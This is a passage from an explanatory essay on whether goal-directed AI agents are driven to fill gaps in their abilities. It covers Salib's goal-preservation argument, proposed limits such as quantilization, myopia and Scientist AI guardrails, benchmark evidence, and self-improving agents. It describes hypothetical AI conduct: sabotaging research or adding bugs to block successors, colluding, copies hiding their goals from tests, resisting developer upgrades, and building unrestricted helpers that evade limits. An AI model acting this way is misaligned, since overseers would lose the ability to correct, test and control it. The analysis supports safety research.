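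He thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they might show one another their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. There would also be very few of them at first, and a single AI would not need to coordinate with others. They might even try to stop people from building better AI, by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code, because more capable models would endanger them and people would probably stop running the old ones.

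But an AI can learn what another is planning from its code only if it can interpret that code, which Salib admits may be hard. An AI that could do this well enough to trust a rival might also be able to check its own successor's goal, and would then have less reason to avoid improving itself. Sabotage and secret agreements also require skill at deception and negotiation, which an AI with uneven abilities may lack. And the arrangement could collapse if even one capable AI didn't recognise the danger.

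### Safer ways to improve

An agent can sometimes become more capable without altering its own mind, for example by running on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this carries relatively little risk, but says the agent might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He adds that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. These are good reasons to doubt that an agent could safely become thousands of times faster, but they are less persuasive as reasons not to rent a few more computers.

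The three-skill agent could also add a tool, such as a database of past council votes. This might help a little, and would leave the parameters that hold its goal untouched. Retraining on millions of conversations might help much more, but it would change those parameters. If the database raises the value of the agent's position from 10 to 11 and retraining raises it to 30, the agent can accept a risk of up to 9% from the database and 67% from retraining. The database probably carries almost no risk, so the agent should add it, but it may have no good way to estimate the risk from retraining.

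The agent could also train a copy of itself, test it, and adopt the changes only if the copy still had the right goal. This would catch careless mistakes. But a copy with a different goal would have a reason to hide it until the test was over, and the agent might not be able to tell.

Some goals may also be easier to check than others. An agent that wants to count grains of sand can give its successor some sand and watch, but it is much less clear how an agent that wants justice would test whether its successor wants it too. If so, agents with simple goals would have less reason to fear improvement. Salib's example of bending and casting weakens this argument, since a simple reward may still teach an agent a goal that is hard to describe or pass on.

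Salib's argument gives an agent a reason to avoid retraining itself, and Gans's gives it a reason to avoid helpers that seek power. Neither argument applies to tools with no goals of their own. An agent persuaded by both would use such tools where it could for tasks it does poorly, so its own abilities would remain uneven even as it became able to do more.

Developers can also improve a model by retraining it without its consent, and they already use AI systems to help build new ones. Salib recognises that people themselves could push AI past human ability. An AI's fear of improvement may then affect what it chooses to do but not how general it becomes.

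### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal

So far the argument has assumed that an agent has a reason to keep its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the standard argument for this assumption. If an agent cares only about maximising a utility function, and can predict that an action will change that function, it won't take the action, because afterwards it would no longer be maximising the original. The bias toward unchanged desires that Gallow found also supports this assumption.

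Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take the necessary means to the goals it has, not to keep those goals. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a piece of cake on Tuesday. They argue that she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time, because she misses no cake while she still has the goal.

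A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is giving up something she needs to paint it. Southan and colleagues accept that throwing away the means to one's goal is normally irrational, but say the goal itself is an exception. They argue that Marian would fail at something she still wanted to do if she threw away her brush, but not if she gave up the goal, because she would no longer want to paint the wall.

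Other participants in the discussion describe two ways in which an agent could evaluate the future. Let *s*_t be the state of the world at time *t*, and V_t the values the agent has at that time. The agent could maximise either

E[Σ V_0(*s*_t)] or E[Σ V_t(*s*_t)].

An agent using the formula on the left judges every future state by its current values. It would press Marian's button, and would have reason to fear a successor that wanted something else. An agent using the formula on the right judges each future state by whatever values it will have by then. One participant points out that such an agent would want to give itself a very easy goal to achieve.

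The argument that almost any goal favours general capability concerns agents that choose whatever best achieves their present goal. These agents use the formula on the left, so Salib's argument applies to them. Southan says his paper doesn't depend on either formula. It claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, not that agents will do so, and he accepts that keeping a goal is usually a rational way to achieve it. He also calls the paper's target narrow and finds it plausible that AIs will protect their goals for other reasons.

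If Southan and his colleagues are right, an agent could rationally accept an improvement that it knew would change its goal. This weakens Salib's reason for expecting agents to avoid improving themselves. It also weakens the case for improving, because an agent could change its goal instead. For example, an agent that can't get its permit without learning persuasion could stop wanting to build the bridge.

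## Goals and designs that weaken the pressure

How strongly an agent is pushed to acquire the skills it lacks also depends on how its designers specify its goal and what they let it do. They can weaken the pressure by making new skills less useful to the agent or harder to acquire. They could also remove its means of learning, or change its decision rule so that it doesn't pursue every skill with a positive net value.

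### The agent that wants 32 paper clips

Limiting how much an agent wants may not remove the benefit of gaining more resources and skill. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paper clips. Even after making them, the agent can't be certain it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or one of the clips might not meet the specification. If it maximises expected utility, it could therefore keep checking its work and acquiring resources for further checks.

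Suppose success is worth 100 points, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk.

| Check | Risk of a fault beforehand | Points gained | Net gain if a check costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.01% | 0.009 | −0.041 |
| Fourth | 0.001% | 0.0009 | −0.0491 |

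The gains from checking shrink quickly but never reach zero. Bostrom's agent keeps checking because it has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it cares about. If each check subtracts 0.05 points, the agent stops after two.

The agent is never quite indifferent, so telling it to stop whenever it is indifferent would not work. The designer also has to write a penalty for using resources into the goal. Even if electricity and steel are expensive, the agent doesn't mind using them up unless this makes the 32 clips less likely. Bostrom also expects resources to become much easier to acquire as technology matures. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could have a reason to send self-copying probes to other stars, because the extra resources would let it build stronger defences and calculate better ways of using the planet.

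Unlike the goal of the agent that calculates digits of pi, a limited goal caps how much new skills are worth. If the agent can never score more than V_max and already expects V(*K*), all the skills it might learn are together worth at most V_max − V(*K*). An agent that already expects 99 points out of 100 should refuse any skill if learning it means giving up more than one point.

But the ceiling depends on how far the agent is from success, and a small goal can still be hard to achieve. If a rival plans to seize the steel and the agent has only a 60% chance of making its clips, new skills could raise that chance by up to 40 percentage points. Learning to hide the steel, or to persuade the rival to leave it alone, might then be well worth the effort.

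### Deadlines and discounting

A near deadline reduces the benefit of a skill by leaving less time to use it, as with the agent that has to deliver milk at once. The bridge builder with no trading partners spent 100 hours learning to design and needed another 150 to make up the lost work. If its goal counts only sections finished within 250 hours, it gains nothing by learning to design.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a related conclusion from Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only if a given end is to be achieved. He argues that AI systems develop robust instrumental tendencies when they pursue an end over an extended period in particular environments. A short deadline removes one of these conditions, the extended period.

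Deadlines do little against fast learning. An agent that can download the design skill in six minutes would still do so with a week left. A deadline also doesn't make the agent stop, because once it has passed, every action is equally good by the agent's goal, including more learning. The designer could add a small penalty for acting that still counts after the deadline, which would make stopping the better choice.

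Steep discounting has a similar effect without a fixed date. Suppose learning a skill loses the agent 10 points now and gains it 3 points every year from next year on. If the agent multiplies the value of points by γ for each year of delay, those gains are worth 3γ/(1 − γ) today, so it should learn the skill only if γ is above about 0.77. The gains are worth 27 points at γ = 0.9 but only 3 at γ = 0.5.

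Bostrom explains why discounting the future may never stop an agent from expanding. The resources gained from a probe launched in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to the agent today. But the agent discounts the resources needed to launch the probe by the same factor, so the launch can still be worthwhile when the time comes.

How much discounting weakens the pressure depends on the delay between investing in a skill and benefiting from it. An agent that halves the value of each successive year would still give up 10 points today to gain 11 tomorrow, because one day of discounting reduces the 11 to about 10.98. A long series of small, quick improvements could therefore take an impatient agent as far as a patient one. Discounting is likely to be a weaker safeguard when agents learn faster.

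### Myopia

A myopic agent chooses each action to maximise only its expected immediate reward, E[R_*t*], whereas an ordinary agent maximises E[Σ γ^*k* R_(*t*+*k*)], the expected sum of its discounted future rewards. A myopic agent therefore will not learn a skill if doing so lowers its immediate reward, however much the skill would raise later rewards. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend short planning horizons as one way to make an agent less able to form complex and dangerous plans.

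How much this achieves depends on what counts as one step. If a step is a whole working day, the agent can spend the morning learning a skill it will use in the afternoon.

The reward can also lead a short-sighted agent to prepare for the future. A chess program that looks only one move ahead will still prepare an attack if it scores each position by the chance of eventually winning. Similarly, suppose a supervisor rewards an agent for each action that seems sensible. If the supervisor thinks it sensible to study persuasion before a hearing, the agent will study, even though only the supervisor has thought beyond the next reward.

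### An aversion to gaining capability

A designer could instead make the agent dislike becoming more capable, which would count against the benefits of improving. This differs from the reluctance Salib predicts, in which AIs avoid improvement to protect their goals. An agent with this dislike would refuse a new skill even if it knew that its goal was safe.

Learning to argue for the permit had a net value of 15 points in the earlier example, so an aversion worth 20 points would prevent it. But no fixed penalty will deter every agent. The agent that calculates pi expected to gain ten billion digits from a gamble on self-improvement, so it would accept a penalty of 20 digits.

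An absolute prohibition avoids that problem but has to specify what counts as a capability. An agent that learns the name of the council's chair has become slightly better at persuasion. The agent can hardly work if the rule forbids this, but if the rule allows any amount of learning about the council, the agent may become an expert on how to influence it.

The designer must also choose between forbidding certain acts and giving the agent a quantity to minimise. An agent told to minimise its future capability has a reason to stop its developers from upgrading it. It might need to learn deception or computer security to do so, accepting a small gain in capability now to prevent a larger one later. A rule against taking part in its own improvement avoids this problem, but gives the agent no reason to object when someone else improves it.

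### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 99 points, an agent that wants 32 paper clips could stop as soon as it had made them, even if there were no penalty for each check. Satisficing changes only how the agent chooses, not the value of any skill.

The weakness of satisficing is that many plans may pass the threshold. Stopping now is acceptable to the agent, but so is spending ten years becoming the world's greatest expert on paper clips. We can't predict what a satisficer will do without knowing how it picks among acceptable plans.

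### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more definite rule called quantilization in a 2016 paper. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), she intended it as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising expected utility.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as what a person might do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by their expected utility and takes the best ones until their combined probability under D is *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D:

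Q(*a*) = D(*a*)/*q* for actions in the top group, and 0 for all others.

An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that Q(*a*) is at most D(*a*)/*q*, even for such an action.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary actions is an attempt to gain new capability, and the agent samples from the top 1 per cent of ordinary actions. The chance that it seeks new capability is then at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1 per cent. It reaches that limit only if all the capability-seeking actions rank in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser would always seek new capability if doing so ranked first.

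| Value of *q* | The agent samples from | Greatest chance that it seeks capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ordinary behaviour | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | The top 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | The top 1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | The top 0.01% | 100% |

The designer of a quantilizer has to trade performance against protection. If the quantilizer chooses from the top fraction *q* of actions, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under ordinary behaviour, which limits the expected harm. MIRI explains that relying on the top 1 per cent causes at most 100 times the expected harm of relying on ordinary behaviour.

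*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, treats Taylor's optimality theorem as the important result. By this theorem, no rule gives a better guarantee than quantilization if all we know about the true cost is that ordinary behaviour keeps it within some limit on average. The discussion also compares quantilization to a penalty that developers already use when training language models on human feedback, to discourage a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour.

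The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If the agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of seeking new capability at each decision, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 decisions, and it may keep any skill it learns. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A more basic difficulty is that people learn things all the time. If a person facing a hostile council would study persuasion in one case out of a hundred, an agent sampling from the top 1 per cent could do so in every case without exceeding its limit. Quantilization therefore protects far better against acts that are rare in ordinary behaviour, such as redesigning one's own mind, than against gradually acquiring ordinary skills, which could be enough to even out a jagged profile.

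The base distribution can also affect whether a quantilizer tends to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing among the decision rules that tend to seek power, but its result uses a base distribution that gives every option equal weight, so a region with more options starts out with more probability. A distribution based on cautious human behaviour need not favour that region.

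Carey finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee against a badly specified reward when the part the designer left out could be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. If that part could also be arbitrarily good, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

He also compared quantilizers with imitators and reward maximisers on three simulated tasks. In one, the designer wanted a robot to hop forward, but the stated reward was for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat maximisers on the designer's true measure in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitators only on the hopping task, and only with *q* = 0.01; on the other two tasks they did somewhat worse. These results are mildly encouraging about misspecified rewards, but none of the tasks tested whether an agent would try to gain new capabilities.

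Some researchers want to abandon maximisation more completely. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes work on agents that have no utility function, on the grounds that perhaps no such function captures what people want. This avoids ranking actions by a flawed measure, but it doesn't by itself prevent an agent from learning, since even a modest aspiration may require a new skill.

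### Agents that cannot redesign themselves

Yudkowsky's known-algorithm non-self-improving agent has limited means of improvement. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, on Arbital, a site that explains technical ideas, describes a system that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. It might get its power from running on a very large computer cluster, while people continuously monitor what it is working on. According to the article, this design would make several safety problems much simpler, including how to limit dangerous capabilities.

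The design restricts changes to the agent's algorithm but not what the agent learns. In a discussion below the article, a defender of the idea says that a neural network in training could count as "improving itself", but that training doesn't make the algorithm too complex for humans to understand. An agent under this design could therefore raise its persuasion score from 0.2 to 0.8 by practising. Another commenter asks how to classify an agent that keeps finding better features in its data and training itself on them, which might reach general intelligence without rewriting its code.

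To keep an agent's capability profile itself narrow, a designer also has to restrict its training. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an agent on limited data for one task, such as driving a car, and letting it act only in that domain. They think such agents might be safe enough to operate, though several agents could collude.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' main proposal is to keep general capability but remove the goal. They argue that an AI system needs three things to pose a serious risk of escaping human control: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a drive toward some outcomes over others. Their "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent, but it would have no persistent goals and could act only by estimating probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use these theories to estimate how likely an answer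 to a question is, without carrying memory from one question to the next.

If such a system had no final goal, a new skill could not improve its chances of achieving one. It might still become very general, because its developers would train it to answer questions on any subject. A Scientist AI might know a great deal about persuasion, for example, but it would have no reason of its own to learn more.

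Training a predictor might still give it a goal. A system with the goal of predicting accurately could have a reason to acquire more computers or to make the world easier to predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) respond that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions, so it would get no reward for acquiring computers. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and choose between versions by how well each fits that data. If they later recorded what happened after a prediction, they could use the record only to train a future version.

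They also want the data to separate facts from claims. A message in which someone begs not to be switched off would enter the data as evidence that the person wrote it. The predictor would have to explain why the person wrote the message instead of learning to write similar ones.

A dangerous predictor might still arise by accident, so the 2026 paper proves a limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

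All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

Those numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training doesn't directly favour such predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the safety guarantee depends on them. The paper also specifies what separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for doing it. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting,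 or agents that people build around a predictor.

### What a limited agent might build

An agent can respect every limit on itself and still build something without those limits. Omohundro made this point about an aversion to self-modification, and it applies to most of the other proposals.

The agent that wants 32 paper clips could build a machine that checks them forever. If its goal deducts points only for checks the agent performs itself, it loses nothing when the machine checks. Deducting points for every check that results from the agent's actions, no matter what performs it, would fix this. A penalty for building the machine could also work. The agent has only 0.01 points left to gain after its second check, so any larger penalty makes the machine not worth building.

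Goals with deadlines create a different problem. An agent that cares only about what happens before Friday has no reason to make its helper stop on Friday, and adding an off switch would take time. The helper could go on learning long after the deadline.

MIRI notes that building a maximiser can be an excellent way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. Quantilization partly addresses this problem. If ordinary people would hand the task to an unlimited maximiser only once in a million cases, a quantilizer sampling from the top 1 per cent of the actions people would take would do so at most once in 10,000. This protection depends on such delegation staying rare. If people come to hand much of their work to powerful AI agents, delegation will be common in the behaviour a quantilizer is trained on.

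Arbital makes a similar point about agents that cannot redesign themselves. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic quickly, so they invented calculators. An agent that thinks differently from how it would like to think might likewise build tools to think for it. Arbital says that people might have to supervise the agent constantly to catch this, and might still miss some cases. It suggests more research on how to keep the agent's actual way of thinking close to the one it would prefer.

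A Scientist AI with no goals would have no reason to build a successor, but Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn it into an agent. A program could repeatedly query it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed the results back as new questions. The resulting agent could have instrumental reasons to gain new skills, even though the Scientist AI inside it had none.

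Their reply is to use another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an answer or action leads to harm, and block it if the probability was too high. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety wouldn't depend on the forecast alone. Even a reliable guardrail would block only harm, so an agent could still acquire many skills that each looked harmless, unless the guardrail also considered what they made possible together.

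### Whether developers would keep the limits

Developers may prefer systems without these limits if the limits make their products worse. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies are already working on generalist agents that can do almost anything a person can.

On Arbital, one commenter sees little difference between an AI that modifies itself and one that helps people design better AI. On this view, banning self-improvement means agreeing to use very inefficient systems and resisting the competitive pressure to replace them. The commenter thinks the world would do this only if convinced that the danger was extreme. A defender of the idea replies that not everyone would have to give up self-improvement. An organisation with much more computing power than its rivals, and perhaps better algorithms, might forgo the gains and still reach advanced AI first. According to Arbital,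 nobody knows whether this would be possible, because it depends on how much self-improvement adds and at what stage.

Other proponents try to design limits that take away less of a system's usefulness. According to MIRI, Taylor suggests that a quantilizer might get many of the benefits of maximising if it had to keep its impact low only within a specified domain. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI could greatly speed up scientific research, and that more computing power would make it safer and more accurate. They also designed the Scientist AI to work as a guardrail for other people's agents, so it could be useful even if companies kept building them. But they don't expect technical measures to be enough, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.

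Some of these limits would be less unpopular than others. Someone who orders 32 paper clips has no use for endless checking, so penalizing the agent for each check would make it a better product. A deadline or a spending limit also suits many ordinary jobs. Myopia and a ban on learning would be more unpopular, because they prevent an agent from preparing for difficult work or improving with experience.

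Even a popular limit, such as giving an agent only short-term goals, may apply at the wrong level. Fourie notes that an AI system has several layers, from the trained model to the service and the institution around it, and that people may impose different ends on each. A company could give an agent a new one-day goal every morning and save whatever it learned the day before. No single day's goal would justify a hundred hours of study, but the company, which plans years ahead, could pay for the training itself.

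## What AI systems show about uneven profiles and who fills the gaps

An agent's persuasion score can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 because a company trained it in persuasion or because the agent decided to study persuasion. Test scores collected over several years can therefore show whether AI systems' abilities have become more even, but not whether the systems' own goals contributed. Finding that out requires experiments in which an agent can choose whether to learn.

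### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), in the ten domains of their definition of AGI. The table gives each score as a percentage of the domain's maximum, which represents the level of a well-educated adult.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | +40 |
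| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | +70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 27 | 57 | +30 |

Whether GPT-5's profile is more even than GPT-4's depends on the measure. The gap between the best and worst domains grew from 80 points to 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, grew from 27 to 31. But the average doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about the size of the average to a little over half of it. The number of domains with a score of zero also fell from four to one. GPT-5 is therefore closer to a general profile, though it still scored 40 or less in half the domains.

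The four domains in which GPT-4 scored zero gained an average of 42.5 points with GPT-5, about twice as much as the other six. This difference may reflect greater room to improve rather than catching up, since a domain that starts at 80 can gain only 20 points. As a share of the points still available, the gains were almost the same, at 43% for the four weakest domains and 39% for the other six. Two models also can't establish a trend, and GPT-5 is no longer current.

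Long-term memory storage, the domain where GPT-5 still scored zero, is the ability to learn new information and keep it. An agent would need this ability to close its other gaps through practice. If it forgets every conversation with the council, it can't learn from them to be more persuasive. It could keep notes, or its developers could retrain it on the conversations, but the model couldn't improve this way without such help.

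Fourati rescored the same two profiles with a penalty for weak domains, by averaging the generalised mean over values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 got 7% and GPT-5 got 24%. These results depend heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%.

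Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30% in memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its average is only three points higher, but its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. That increase would measure the value of better memory storage if the ten abilities were complementary, as the formula assumes. To support the penalty, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to its average. This is weak support, because harder or easier puzzles would have produced different percentages.

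### What a general factor leaves out

Other researchers summarise progress with a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a general capability score of 126 to GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 162 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A rise like this could come from improvement at tasks that earlier models already did well, improvement at other tasks, or both.

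Factor analysis uses more of the data. It estimates how much of the variation between models a single common factor could explain. As with Spearman's *g* in people, a strong factor doesn't mean that any model has an even profile.

| Model | Planning | Coding | Persuasion | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
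| Third | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Scores on all three skills rise and are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, even though persuasion hardly improves and the gap keeps growing. The analysis doesn't show this because it first rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread, which removes any sign that all three models are bad at persuasion.

Real models do have a strong common factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, using the 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had complete results. The first of three extracted factors explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks,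 and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%. In people, the first component usually explains 40–60%.

The number of factors varies more between studies than these figures suggest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 29 language models in which the largest factor, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the shared variance. Zhu mentions another that found eight factors, using 44 benchmarks and a more permissive rule for counting factors. The results also depend on which benchmarks are used. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own 75% figure partly as evidence of a defect in current testing, since it implies that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Models' scores on tests of the same ability will correlate, however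 uneven their other abilities are.

Time also strengthens the common factor. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that early models are bad at nearly everything and late ones are good at nearly everything, so any sample that mixes them will show strong correlations between benchmarks. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. Removing the date trend from each benchmark lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With only one configuration for each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

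Krakauer looked for changes in the common factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released in the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Models that reason step by step before answering appeared in the last period, and Krakauer suggests that ability may have begun to split into depth of search and breadth of recall.

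The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four models. With so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance, whatever the scores are. Older benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the maximum, which can weaken correlations even if no model has become more specialised. Krakauer calls the results provisional. Zhu's larger sample from 2026 still has a dominant factor, but it uses different benchmarks and a different method, so comparing the two results doesn't show a trend over time.

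For each of four benchmarks that imitate professional work, Zhu also tried to predict a model's result from its results on the other eleven. The average of the other results explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, but that advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. A model's overall standing is therefore a good guide to its rank on a new, similar benchmark, but it tells us much less about whether any model will do well there, which is what we need to know to find a gap that all models share.

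### A gap that closed and a gap that remained

The history of one benchmark shows how quickly a shared gap can close. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore each game, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve every game, but when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%.

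Later scores on the private games rose slowly at first and then very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The technology news site TNW explains in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to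 62.7%.

Some of what looked like a weakness in reasoning was a lack of access to what the model had already worked out. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

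Robotics remains a weakness for newer models. In a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026, nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Each model had five practice runs at a task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and then attempted the task in unfamiliar surroundings. All nine got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none got any laundry into a washing machine, and that they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was a persistent problem, and every robot that moved a box onto a shelf did it by pressing the box between its palms.

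The average score also hides this unevenness. GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.1 out of 100 across the ten tasks and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0, but neither loaded any laundry.

The models' own abilities may not be the only cause. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, an Astra model stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the original controls and all ten with modified ones.

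A newer model can also get worse at some things. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but regressed in many forms of usefulness. That is one user's opinion, but it fits a pattern in which some gaps close while others remain or appear.

### Gaps that developers fill

Developers have reasons to fill gaps in their models' abilities, whatever the models' goals are. Customers complain about weaknesses, and rivals advertise models that don't have them. Krakauer notes that AI companies optimise their models against benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence testing doesn't have. ARC Prize designs each new benchmark to go beyond what the last one tested, so publishing it also gives developers a list of things to work on.

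How a system is trained can create gaps in its abilities as well as close them. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* proves, within its model of training, that concentrating updates on a few directions makes the system's gains uneven by at least a certain amount. This is a mathematical argument rather than a measurement.

Some gaps may also close as a side effect. If planning and persuasion overlap, a company that trains a model only on planning could also improve its persuasion. The correlations between benchmarks are compatible with this but don't establish it, because companies usually train new models on more of everything at once. Salib's prediction of a plateau is about what AIs would choose, so improvement from developers' training doesn't count against it.

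AI systems now do part of the developers' work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figures are self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They cover work under human supervision, and a model can lead a project without having chosen its purpose. If a researcher asks Claude to improve a successor's persuasion and Claude plans and runs the whole project, the reason for filling that gap still comes from the researcher.

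### Agents with instructions to improve themselves

Some experimental agents do change themselves. They are based on the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected utility. This resembles the net-value test for a new skill, with value measured by the machine's own goal. Nobody found a practical way to build one, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how later designs replaced the proof with an experiment.

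Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, start with a coding agent and build up an archive of its descendants. The system repeats four steps:

1. It selects some agents from the archive as parents.
2. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agents.
4. It adds the successful ones to the archive and discards the rest.

Keeping an archive lets the search return to an older agent and try a different path. This helps when, as under the product rule described earlier, an agent gains nothing from one missing skill until it also has another. A search that kept only the current best agent might never get past the first change.

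Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that becomes a better coder may also become better at improving itself. This is a small-scale version of what Bostrom calls intelligence amplification, but it sharpens a skill the coding agent already has. Zhang and colleagues also set the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. So the researchers decided that the agents would improve and what would count as an improvement.

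Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. An agent with modest abilities could then be a good parent if its descendants do well, a difference similar to that between direct and indirect reach. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this approach with gains across domains.

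Gains across several domains are better evidence that an agent's abilities are broadening than a coding agent's gains in coding. They suggest that one method of self-improvement can help with several kinds of task, which Bostrom's critics doubted. They don't show whether an agent with some other goal would use the method, because these systems were assigned to improve.

### Agents that build what a task requires

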